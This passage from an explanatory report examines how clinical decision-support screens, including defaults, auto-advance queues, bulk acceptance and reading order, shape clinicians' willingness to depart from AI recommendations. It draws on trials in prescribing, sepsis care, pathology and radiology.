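A more serious gap is that none of the default trials measured how often clinicians followed the default despite having a good value-based reason to depart from it. When 90% of referrals go ahead, some clinicians have agreed, some have not read the message, and some may have had doubts they didn't think were worth a reply. The New York comments show that patients' wishes are sometimes the reason for declining, but clinicians commented on only 1.2% of alerts, so nobody knows how often this happens.

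### Screens without a preselected answer

The simplest alternative is to leave every box empty and make the clinician choose. Besides the Memphis study, some evidence comes from trials involving statins, which lower cholesterol. The review *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* describes a trial in 28 US primary care practices that combined a prompt asking doctors to choose actively with monthly feedback on how they compared with colleagues. Statin prescribing rose by 5.5 percentage points. Another review, *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management*, includes a trial in which prompts made no difference among 82 cardiologists. So empty boxes needn't mean that doctors forget to treat, but the feedback may explain much of the increase in the primary care trial.

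Designers could give several options equal prominence, since leaving a box empty doesn't help much if the screen still prints one option in bold. In the 2023 sepsis study, one display charted five possible treatments with how often clinicians had used each and how patients had fared. Several participants liked being able to compare outcomes, but others worried that novices would copy whatever was common. Participants also rated the cases as harder than they did without AI, which isn't necessarily a fault, since the cases were hard.

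Equal prominence is difficult to achieve because one option has to come first, and Chapman and colleagues note that clinicians tend to pick the first option listed. One doctor in the 2026 study also objected to long lists, asking why he should have to look at options C and D if no reasonable colleague would choose them. But when that study's displays showed no clear favourite, some doctors found it freeing. One concluded that "there's probably not one right answer" and that he should simply choose. A clinician who thinks this way is freer to ask what the patient wants.

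A third design ties each option to something the patient might care about. Mrs. Doyle's card could have listed surgery as the best chance of a cure, radiotherapy as treatment without an operation, and a scan in three months as a way to keep caring for her husband for now, at the risk that the cancer grows. Her specialist would then have been choosing among goals, and the scan would have been on the card. This design looks like the best fit for value-based departures, but it has had little testing. Designers can easily miss it. Basu asked the four language models for one "primary recommendation," two alternatives, and a yes or no on whether the patient's values had influenced the result, but didn't ask which alternative would suit which patient. Designers would also need to choose the goals on the card carefully. Some of the doctors in the 2026 study thought the risk of death was the right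 outcome to predict in sepsis, while others cared more about getting patients off blood-pressure drugs.

The most cautious design shows evidence or predictions without recommending an action. The crisis-line experiment supports this approach, since clinicians who saw flags from the biased model kept their own judgement. Flags from an unbiased model still influenced clinicians, raising their odds of calling the police by about 57%.

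The evidence from emergency care is less clear. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases and limited time to decide whether each patient needed a transfusion or brain surgery. Clinicians made more correct decisions with an AI summary and recommendation than without AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions. But the difference between the two AI displays wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a recommendation helps. The cases also had correct answers, unlike Mrs. Doyle's choice.

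*Owning Decisions*, a paper on who owns a decision made with AI, argues that descriptive systems can favour some goals over others even though they leave the final value judgement to a person. For example, a panel that showed Mrs. Doyle's five-year survival under each treatment but left out breathlessness would push her towards surgery without recommending it.

Mwadime proposes, but hasn't tested, changes that would work with most of these designs: an expandable "why this recommendation?" section, a free-text field for adding context, visible uncertainty, alternative pathways, and an override button that is part of the normal workflow. The override button directly addresses the feeling that departing from a recommendation is an exception. The "why" section is less certain to help. In the 2023 sepsis study, explanations made clinicians rate the AI as more useful and feel more confident, but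 didn't noticeably change how often they followed it. An explanation may still help a clinician see that the tool has left out the patient's husband.

### Partial agreement and the "modify" button

In a 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians mostly did something other than simply accept or reject a model's recommendations, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The model recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for the next four hours. The 24 clinicians talked through their decisions aloud, and the researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups.

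| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Decided as they would have without them |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts, and dropped, changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation completely or set it aside |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least some part every time |

Half the clinicians negotiated. One agreed in principle with a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and add the drug a couple of hours later if they didn't work. Another already planned to give fluid and welcomed the model's suggestion of how much. The suggested amounts caused trouble because the model could choose only from fixed dose ranges. One clinician compared 75 ml over four hours to "sprinkling water on her." Seniority didn't seem to explain how clinicians responded to the model, and both of those who relied on it were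 senior physicians.

In the 2026 study, Sivaraman and colleagues found the same habit, which they now call adaptation. Doctors often adapted the AI's plan when it was more aggressive than their usual practice, by delaying a drug or making it depend on how the patient responded to a gentler treatment. Outright rejection could also be productive. One doctor disagreed with advice to withhold vasopressors and, in working out why, identified a possible kidney and liver complication that strengthened the case for giving them. The study did not test whether any of these decisions were better for patients.

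A card with only "accept" and "dismiss" buttons doesn't allow for this kind of thinking. A "modify" button would let the clinician edit the plan directly. Mrs. Doyle's specialist could have kept the lung function tests, removed the referral and the heart scan, and added a CT in three months, followed by another discussion of surgery. In many value-based departures, the patient accepts the aim of the treatment but wants it later, in a smaller dose, or without one component.

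An "accept with changes" button would also make the records more accurate. Without it, a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug at half the dose is recorded as either accepting or overriding the recommendation, and both are misleading. Sivaraman and colleagues warned in 2023 that acceptance rates alone are a poor measure of how much an AI has influenced treatment. IHE's imaging profile already lets radiologists accept a finding with changes, and treatment cards could offer the same option.

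A clinician who modifies the tool's plan may keep more of it than she would have chosen from scratch. Editing a surgical plan is a bad way to write one for a patient who wants no cancer treatment. The card should therefore also have a blank option that is as easy to reach as the others.

### When a default is the right choice

Defaults are well justified when nearly every patient should get the same care and clinicians keep failing to provide it. Treatment thresholds can help developers check whether the first condition holds. The two men with chest pain had thresholds of 10% and 30%. If a scoring tool estimates the risk of a clot at 60%, both should have blood thinners, and preselecting the drug saves time without disadvantaging either. If the estimate is 20%, preselecting the drug is right only for the first man. A tool could preselect treatment only when the risk is well above most patients'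 thresholds, and leave the boxes empty when the risk falls among them. The developer would have to ask patients what their thresholds are.

It also helps to base the default on what patients use. In *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022) lowered the preset quantity after tonsil surgery from 30 doses to 12, based on patients' own reports of how much they had needed. The Bronx trial instead based its default of 10 tablets on clinical judgement and the published literature. Overall, its patients did not come back for more, but 10 tablets was probably too few for some of them. In an exploratory analysis, repeat prescriptions rose by 4.8 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.7 points among patients prescribed the more tightly controlled opioids, relative to those prescribed other opioids.

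Chapman and colleagues would limit their randomised defaults to standard treatments that doctors already use interchangeably. This is sensible, though a particular patient may still prefer one of two treatments that are equal on average. Two bowel preparations may work equally well before a colonoscopy, but someone who vomited after one last year will want the other. Such a trial may also have to run without patients' explicit consent, and whether that is acceptable is unsettled.

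The Tennessee trial is the best argument for defaults, largely because its default only triggered a phone call offering patients a palliative care appointment, which they could decline. Of the 265 patients whose clinicians hadn't opted out, 166 agreed to an appointment. The default moved the decision from oncologists, some of whom think of palliative care as something for the last weeks of life, to patients. The benefits were limited. Among patients who died during the study, 6% at the default clinics had cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16% at the other clinics. Patients did not report a better quality of life or feel better understood, though many never completed the follow-up survey.

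A cancer clinic could apply this idea to the surgery card by preselecting a conversation with a surgeon and leaving the operation unticked. Dr. Hale's patient Mr. Brandt would then have heard about his chance of a cure from someone who doesn't share Dr. Hale's dread of operating on old people. Mrs. Doyle, who had already heard about surgery and made up her mind, could have turned down the appointment.

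## Auto-advance and pressure on review time

Mrs. Doyle's specialist dealt with one card during one appointment. Clinicians also review recommendations in long queues, often at the end of the day, and the extra seconds each disagreement takes add up.

### A queue of a hundred recommendations

At the end of each afternoon, the Doyles' family doctor, Dr. Nolan, reviews a queue of medication changes that software has proposed based on her patients' records. The screen shows one patient at a time, with the proposed change and a line or two of reasons. If she agrees, she presses Enter, the software places the order, and the next patient appears. Moving to the next item as soon as the clinician accepts the current recommendation is called *auto-advance*.

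Item 41 is a recommendation to add a second blood-pressure tablet for Mr. Doyle. His readings are high, so it is medically sound. But he has started spitting out his tablets, and Mrs. Doyle has told Dr. Nolan that each one means a fight at breakfast. She says that when he was well he always wanted as few pills as possible, even if that meant living a year or two less.

Dr. Nolan clicks "Decline" and a menu of reasons opens. None of them fits, so she picks "Other", types a sentence in the required text box and saves it. The screen still shows Mr. Doyle, and she has to click "Next" to reach item 42. If she wanted to phone Mrs. Doyle before deciding, she would have to leave the queue and find her place again.

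The *time gap* is the time it takes to decline a recommendation minus the time it takes to accept one. Both times start after the clinician has decided, so they exclude reading and thinking. If accepting takes 2 seconds and declining takes 25, the gap is 23 seconds. If Dr. Nolan declines 8 of 100 recommendations, she needs 8 × 23 = 184 seconds more than if she had accepted them all.

Most doctors could find three minutes. Finding them is harder if the practice sets a throughput target, say 100 items in 20 minutes, or 12 seconds each. The clicking and typing for each departure take up some of those 20 minutes, leaving less time to read the other items.

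| Departures in 100 items | Time spent accepting and declining | Time left for reading | Reading time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| 8 | 384 seconds | 816 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| 30 | 890 seconds | 310 seconds | 3.1 seconds |

The bottom row shows Dr. Nolan's colleague Dr. Pike, who looks after two nursing homes. Many of his patients are frail and would accept a slightly higher risk of stroke for fewer tablets and less dizziness. If he reads as carefully as Dr. Nolan does, he needs about 28 minutes and misses the target by more than eight. He can meet it by giving each item three seconds, or by accepting 22 of the 30 recommendations that he meant to decline. The practice holds both doctors to the same target, but it is harder for Dr. Pike to meet because more of his patients need something different from what the tool recommends. Radiologists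 face similar time pressure as scan volumes rise.

These figures make the screen look better than it is, because they leave out the conversation that a value-based departure may require. Twelve seconds is very little time for any difficult decision. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with written cases, doctors took a median of 106 seconds per case. One such decision would use up the time allowed for almost nine of Dr. Nolan's items. Even at that pace, doctors working without AI chose an optimal treatment only 47% of the time.

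### What auto-advance does to answers

No published experiment seems to have tested auto-advance in clinical software, so any claim about its effect on clinicians is an inference. The closest tests come from web surveys, where designers use auto-advance to save respondents a click.

In *Testing the Effects of Automated Navigation in a General Population Web Survey*, Bakker, Haan and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people taking a long Dutch health survey to a version where most pages advanced as soon as they answered, or one where they always had to click "next". Among the 1,461 people who finished, auto-advance saved about 0.65 seconds a page, or a little over a minute in total. But people in that group used the navigation buttons more, which largely cancelled out the gain. They were no more likely to answer "I don't know", so auto-advance doesn't seem to have made them put less effort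 into their answers.

An experiment with students in Finland, *Automatic Versus Manual Forwarding in Web Surveys*, gives more cause for concern. Students with auto-advance changed their answers less often than those who moved on by hand. They also enjoyed the survey more and were slightly less likely to give the same answer all the way down a list. The researchers concluded that auto-advance is efficient but may lower the quality of answers to demanding questions. Recognizing that a recommendation that is right for most patients is wrong for Mr. Doyle is also demanding, and Dr. Nolan may remember the breakfasts only after she has pressed Enter.

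The surveys moved on after any answer, whereas her queue moves on only when she accepts the recommendation, so disagreeing halts her visible progress. This very likely affects a tired doctor, but nobody has measured how much.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) provides some evidence about one-click acceptance of clinical text. Participants labelled medical terms in clinical notes with the help of software suggestions. They accepted over 99% of the suggestions that were completely correct. When the software marked the right words but gave them the wrong label, the median user accepted 17% of the suggestions unchanged. For example, six users accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, as the label for apical ballooning, a bulging of the tip of the heart. Flagging the software's confidence made no measurable difference.

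Most of the time, then, users caught the wrong labels. They differed widely in how often they accepted one, and the researchers suggested that the ease of accepting with a single click might be part of the reason.

### A simulated test of the extra step

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) provides the most specific estimate of how an extra step affects overrides, but its clinicians were simulated. Programs stood in for psychologists reviewing an AI's ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress. The study used 276 recorded interviews to run 480,000 simulated reviews, 10,000 for each of 48 combinations of screen design, time budget and reviewing style. Accepting a rating always took one click. Half of the combinations required an extra confirmation step to override a rating, and acceptance was 22.9 percentage points higher in those.

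The program's rules build in much of this result, so it isn't a forecast of how real psychologists would behave. Each simulated psychologist has a probability of accepting, raising or lowering the AI's rating, and the program draws an action at random from these. If it draws an override whose probability is below a cutoff representing friction, it turns the override into an acceptance. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if extra effort made clinicians drop their less likely overrides, but doesn't test whether extra effort has that effect.

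The study by Cenacchi and colleagues provides little evidence about time pressure. It compared short and long time budgets, but the published rule for choosing an action contains no term for time. They report that short budgets made decisions faster, but 95% of all decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, which is the speed of automated clicks rather than human decisions.

Cenacchi and colleagues treat the higher acceptance as a benefit and call the extra step a "calibrated guardrail" that preserves clinicians' autonomy. They would be right if the lost overrides were careless, but the rule removes overrides because they are improbable. A good value-based departure may be improbable too, since it often depends on something unusual about the patient. The simulation doesn't measure whether patients got what they wanted. Cenacchi and colleagues do advise researchers to label such results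 as simulated and to adjust the model to real clinicians' behaviour before anyone relies on it.

### Pathologists against the clock

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), prepared for CHI 2025, a conference on how people use computers, reports an experiment with 28 people who work in pathology. All but three were qualified pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Their task was to estimate from an image of tissue what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour.

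Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a 10-second countdown ran at the top of the page, and the image blurred when three-quarters of the time had passed. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended. The AI was a working model that did well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

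Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. A pathologist who first estimated 20%, saw that the AI estimated 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5, because she moved halfway to the AI's estimate. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant increase.

Rosbach and colleagues mainly studied *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They looked at cases in which the pathologist and the AI were wrong in the same direction. Without a countdown, pathologists' final answers were closer to the AI's estimate when it had roughly agreed with their first one. For every 10 points of additional distance between the AI's estimate and the pathologist's first one, her final answer was 6.5 points further from the AI's. With the countdown, the figure fell to 5.6 points, although the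 researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen the link. They suggest that hurried pathologists followed the AI more whether or not it agreed with them, so that automation bias replaced confirmation bias.

A simpler explanation for the change may be that the countdown made participants give every AI estimate more weight. If a pathologist always moves 35% of the way towards the AI's estimate, 6.5 of every 10 points between them remain. If she moves 44% of the way, 5.6 remain. Rosbach and colleagues found in a further analysis that participants gave more weight to AI estimates close to their own, but they report this only for timed and untimed images together. On either explanation, the pathologists' own judgement counted for less when they were in a hurry.

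In a second paper on the same experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) modelled each final answer as a weighted mix of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the pathologist's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. They also counted how often a wrong AI estimate led someone to abandon a correct judgement about whether a sample contained enough tumour for testing. This happened in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) without the countdown and the same number with it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to show that time pressure made the errors larger.

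Even with the countdown running, the AI reduced participants' average error from 15.3 points to 12.2. A busy laboratory would have good reason to want it, and relying more on an accurate tool is fine when the question has a right answer. But when the decision is about Mr. Doyle's second tablet, a doctor who relies more on the software gives less weight to what Mr. Doyle wanted.

In the experiment, a pathologist could type a number far from the AI's as quickly as one close to it, so the shift came from time pressure alone. In a queue like Dr. Nolan's, the extra work of declining a recommendation would push in the same direction. Rosbach and colleagues caution that real time pressure comes more from the volume of cases than from a countdown on each one, and that people may respond to it differently.

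Time pressure doesn't always make people follow an AI's recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's when they had more time. That may be because changing one's mind takes effort. A clinician who has already decided may stick to her decision when rushed, but Dr. Nolan sees the recommendation before she has formed a view, and her quickest option is to press Enter.

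### Accepting a whole list at once

Some queues could let a clinician tick "select all" and approve everything with one action, which is called *bulk acceptance*. There seems to be no published test of bulk acceptance or auto-advance in clinical software, but a dispute in American health insurance gives some idea of how fast bulk acceptance can be.

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system that let them reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Members of Cigna's health plans sued, alleging that the company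 had failed to review claims fairly and thoroughly. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna responded that it uses technology to verify coding.

These doctors were reviewing bills for an insurer that saved money when they said no, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what Dr. Nolan would do with her own patients. But their sign-off was supposed to mean that a qualified doctor had exercised medical judgement, and the system let them give it without looking. Bulk acceptance would let Dr. Nolan do the same. If she accepted 50 items in 10 seconds, she would never see Mr. Doyle's name, and nothing would prompt her to think of what his wife had told her.

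### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to make declining about as quick as accepting, with one key for each. If declining took 5 seconds, Dr. Nolan's eight departures would add 24 seconds to her afternoon instead of 184. A designer could also close the gap by slowing acceptance, but adding 23 seconds to each of the 92 acceptances in every 100 items would add 35 minutes. Such a delay is worth considering only for dangerous orders.

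With existing cervical screening equipment, marking a suspicious cell takes about the same effort as passing over it. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an FDA official, describes a microscope control with a scroll wheel for "Next", "Previous" and "Mark", which a technician can use without looking up from the eyepiece.

Making recommendations quick to decline has drawbacks. The practice would collect fewer typed reasons, and a doctor could dismiss a sound recommendation with as little thought as she might accept a bad one. Declining also can't always be as quick as accepting. If Dr. Nolan wants a lower dose, someone has to enter it, even with a "modify" button.

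The screen should also advance after either answer, so that moving on is no longer a reward for agreeing. However, a declined item may then disappear while it still needs attention. Dr. Nolan may have turned down the tablet intending to check Mr. Doyle's blood pressure again in a month, and by item 60 she will have forgotten. A declined item that needs follow-up should go onto a task list when the screen advances.

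Auto-advance makes an undo button more important, because people often notice a slip just after it has left the screen. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends giving people easy, familiar ways to correct an automated action and letting them revise their corrections. In a prescribing queue, a doctor can only truly undo an order that hasn't been sent. The software could hold routine orders until the doctor finishes the session, though this would mean a short delay for every patient. Urgent orders can't wait, so undoing one would mean cancelling something that a pharmacist or nurse may already have acted on. The button also has to be easy to see. Auto-advance made the Finnish students less likely to change an answer, even though they could go back.

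For value-based departures, "decide later" may be the most useful button. Dr. Nolan often can't know what a patient wants until she has spoken to him or his family. The button lets her postpone the decision about Mr. Doyle, finish the other items and phone his wife, when she would otherwise have to guess or give up her place in the queue. But postponed decisions can pile up, including some about patients who need treatment soon, so each one needs a date and a named person responsible for it. It also mustn't become an acceptance when the date passes, as the Tennessee palliative care referrals did after 48 hours. That default led only to a phone call, whereas this one would put Mr. Doyle on another drug.

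Bulk acceptance is harmless for some items, such as removing duplicate entries from a medication list. Tools should not offer it for any item where a reasonable patient might want something else, which includes starting or stopping most treatments. Accepting 100 items one at a time, at 2 seconds each, takes over three minutes, not counting reading time, compared with 20 seconds in bulk at the Cigna doctor's pace. Someone also has to decide which items are consequential, and a manager under pressure to clear the queue will be tempted to keep that list short.

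All of these changes make it easier to depart from a recommendation, but a tight enough target can still leave clinicians without time to do so. The remaining remedy is to count disagreement as work when setting the target. Cervical screening offers a precedent. A presentation to CLIAC (2012), a US advisory committee on laboratory standards, describes a system that picks out 22 small areas of each slide for a technician to examine. She has to search the whole slide only if she finds something abnormal in those areas.

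Laboratories had been counting these slides in different ways. The FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, issued in 2010, set a single method. A slide counts as 0.5 if the technician looks only at the areas the machine selected, 1 if she searches the whole slide by hand, and 1.5 if she does both. Gutierrez translates these into 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes. A technician's total may not exceed 100 in a working day of at least eight hours. If 8% of her slides need a manual search after the machine's selected areas, she reaches the limit after about 172 slides. If 30% do, she reaches it after 125. The system's earlier limit was 200 slides, which the new method allows only if none of them needs a manual search.

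The machine only selects where to look, so a full search isn't an override. But the method deals with Dr. Pike's problem, because a technician with more difficult slides gets more time for them. The FDA also told laboratories never to treat the maximum as a daily productivity target.

Average times may still be wrong for a particular person. Gutierrez proposed giving each technician her own weights, which the system would update from her performance over the previous two to four weeks. That would suit a careful, slow technician, but one who rushed for a month would get a shorter allowance per slide and so a higher daily limit. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within the range of times recorded in a study of 102 technicians, which would limit this effect.

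A similar rule for the medication queue might allow 20 minutes per 100 items plus 23 seconds for each departure. Dr. Nolan would get about 23 minutes and Dr. Pike about 31, and both would have ten seconds to read each item. The practice would have to pay for the extra minutes. They still wouldn't cover a phone call to Mrs. Doyle, which would need its own time allowance, like any other consultation.

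## Radiology: reading order and disagreement with AI findings

Radiology has the best field data on how often clinicians disagree with AI, because every scan ends in a signed report that researchers can compare with the software's output. Most of these disagreements are factual. Patients' values matter more later, when a doctor has to decide whether to pursue an abnormality.

### Blood-clot alerts in one hospital system

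*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists read at a large US health system. Doctors had ordered all the scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Eight sites began using AI software between August 2019 and July 2022, and a little under half of the scans date from before then.

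When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. Moving scans up the queue can't have made much difference, because for the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan.

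On average, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans that the software flagged and no clot in 97% of those it didn't. The 97% doesn't necessarily show deference, because radiologists found clots in only about 10% of scans. Someone who diagnosed clots in a random 10% of scans would agree with about 90% of the software's negative results but only about 10% of its positive ones, so agreement with the positive results is more informative.

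Radiologists rejected 30% of positive flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have been learning, since a radiologist who rejects a flag and later hears that the patient did have a clot has good reason to take the next one more seriously. Or they may have developed automation bias, getting used to the alerts and examining flagged scans less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that a hospital's wish to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits could push radiologists towards agreement whether or not the software's accuracy justified it.

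Each of these would produce the same falling line. To tell them apart, experts would have to reread the flagged scans without knowing what the software or the first radiologist had concluded. Most of the newly accepted flags would mark real clots if radiologists were learning, while more would be false alarms if they were deferring.

The share of scans with a diagnosed clot showed no discernible change, which is puzzling. The software flagged about 11% of scans, so a fall of 18 percentage points in rejections should have added about two clot diagnoses per 100 scans, correct or not. Perhaps the software was raising fewer doubtful flags by then. The mix of patients had also changed, with emergency departments accounting for 56% of scans before the rollout and 75% after it.

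The vendor recorded how often each radiologist moved the pointer over the preview image before signing a report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by this frequency.

| Alerts the radiologist hovered over | Agreement with positive flags |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

They suggest that the radiologists who hovered least were bypassing the alerts and relying on their own reading, while those who hovered most were inspecting the software's evidence and finding reasons to reject it. If so, two radiologists with the same agreement rate may be working in opposite ways. The group with 91% agreement wasn't necessarily the most accurate, since nobody established which readings were correct.

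Individual agreement rates can also mislead because they rest on so few cases. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, which implies roughly seven flagged scans a year, so one more rejection would lower the year's agreement rate by about 14 points. Some radiologists were still rejecting half the flags in the fifth year, which small numbers may partly explain. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%, while years of experience made no clear difference.

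Few patients had a follow-up scan that might show whether the radiologist or the software had been right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan came with an AI result, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected the software's flag in only 26 of these. On the second scan, radiologist and software agreed that 17 of the 26 had no clot and that eight had one. In another 48 patients with a second scan, the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't flagged. Both found no clot in 26 of them on the second scan.

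These results are weak evidence about the first scan, because a new clot can form within a month and treatment can clear an old one. Even when the radiologist and the software had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of the patients who returned.

### When the software marks nothing

A radiologist can reject an orange alert, but when the software misses an abnormality there is no alert to reject, and the screen looks the same as it would for a healthy patient.

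In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the British NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with marks from a commercial AI product. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the software had missed a cancer and another 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

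When the software missed the cancer, the median reader's sensitivity was 71% without AI (about 10 of the 14 cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). With AI, readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47, which suggests that they searched unmarked images less thoroughly.

The software's false alarms did less harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those mammograms with AI and 21% without it. A news report on the full paper, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did when the software displayed three marks.

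If readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second round, that could also have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. All the readers read without AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of a second reading. The software was wrong in nearly half the test cases, so the figures don't predict how many cancers a real screening programme would miss.

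Other experiments have found larger effects from wrong advice and some benefit from good advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. The most experienced readers were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

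False alarms can mislead inexperienced readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, these readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings.

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at areas that contained real lesions.

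Radiologists may not notice when software makes them less careful. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read brain scans remotely with software that flags bleeding. Only four agreed that they looked less thoroughly after a negative result, and only two agreed that they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression. But 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it, and one wrote, "It could potentially 'frame' me." The survey covered different people and scans from the eye-tracking results, so it doesn't contradict them. It does suggest that hospitals shouldn't rely on radiologists' own reports of how carefully they look.

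### Answering before the software does

In an *independent first read*, the radiologist records her own judgement before seeing the software's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane calls this the "cheapest available protection" against fixing on someone else's answer.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of reading order on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight saw them only after recording their own, which they could then change.

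| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's positive flags | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists rarely disagree, because the right answer is clearest there. Vets who answered first followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. The groups were small, and the difference in agreement with flags was significant only by the researchers' looser-than-usual standard. That difference came almost entirely from findings that didn't need immediate care.

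Answering first seems to have worked mainly because the vets rarely reconsidered. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. But the vets who answered first were less inclined to consult a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. When they identified an urgent finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the other group. Those who answered first may have been overconfident.

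Later experiments suggest the first read is less protective than it seemed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 study, led by Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Readers followed the altered rating in 36% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and changed a correct answer to match it in 34% when they saw it afterwards. Heat maps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both figures. The study had too few readers to draw much from the two-point gap, but committing to an answer didn't reliably stop them from abandoning it.

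*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which doctors made diagnoses with a language-model assistant. Those who made their own diagnosis first ended up agreeing with the assistant more closely than those who used it as they worked, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Accuracy improved by about the same amount in both groups.

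The largest body of evidence comes from a German screening programme where radiologists could choose, for each woman, whether to use an AI-supported viewer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 460,000 women, including 260,739 for whom at least one radiologist used the viewer. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed where to look in an alert that the radiologist had to accept or reject. Alerts appeared for 2,233 women, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, with no increase in recalls.

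These first reads weren't fully independent, because the viewer had already labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal". Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 women with that label. In the other group, where the label was hidden, they found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. That would fit the less thorough searching in the study by Taib and colleagues, but the numbers are small and the radiologists chose when to use the viewer.

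The German radiologists reconsidered far more readily than the vets did. The vets saw AI confidence scores beside all 33 findings and could ignore them, whereas the German software showed an alert only when it rated a mammogram highly suspicious, marked the location on the image and required the radiologist to respond. On this evidence, an independent first read is worthwhile when the main danger is missing something, provided that the software then raises only its strongest disagreements. A recorded first read may also matter in court, because jurors may judge a radiologist who read the images once, with AI, differently from one who read them twice.

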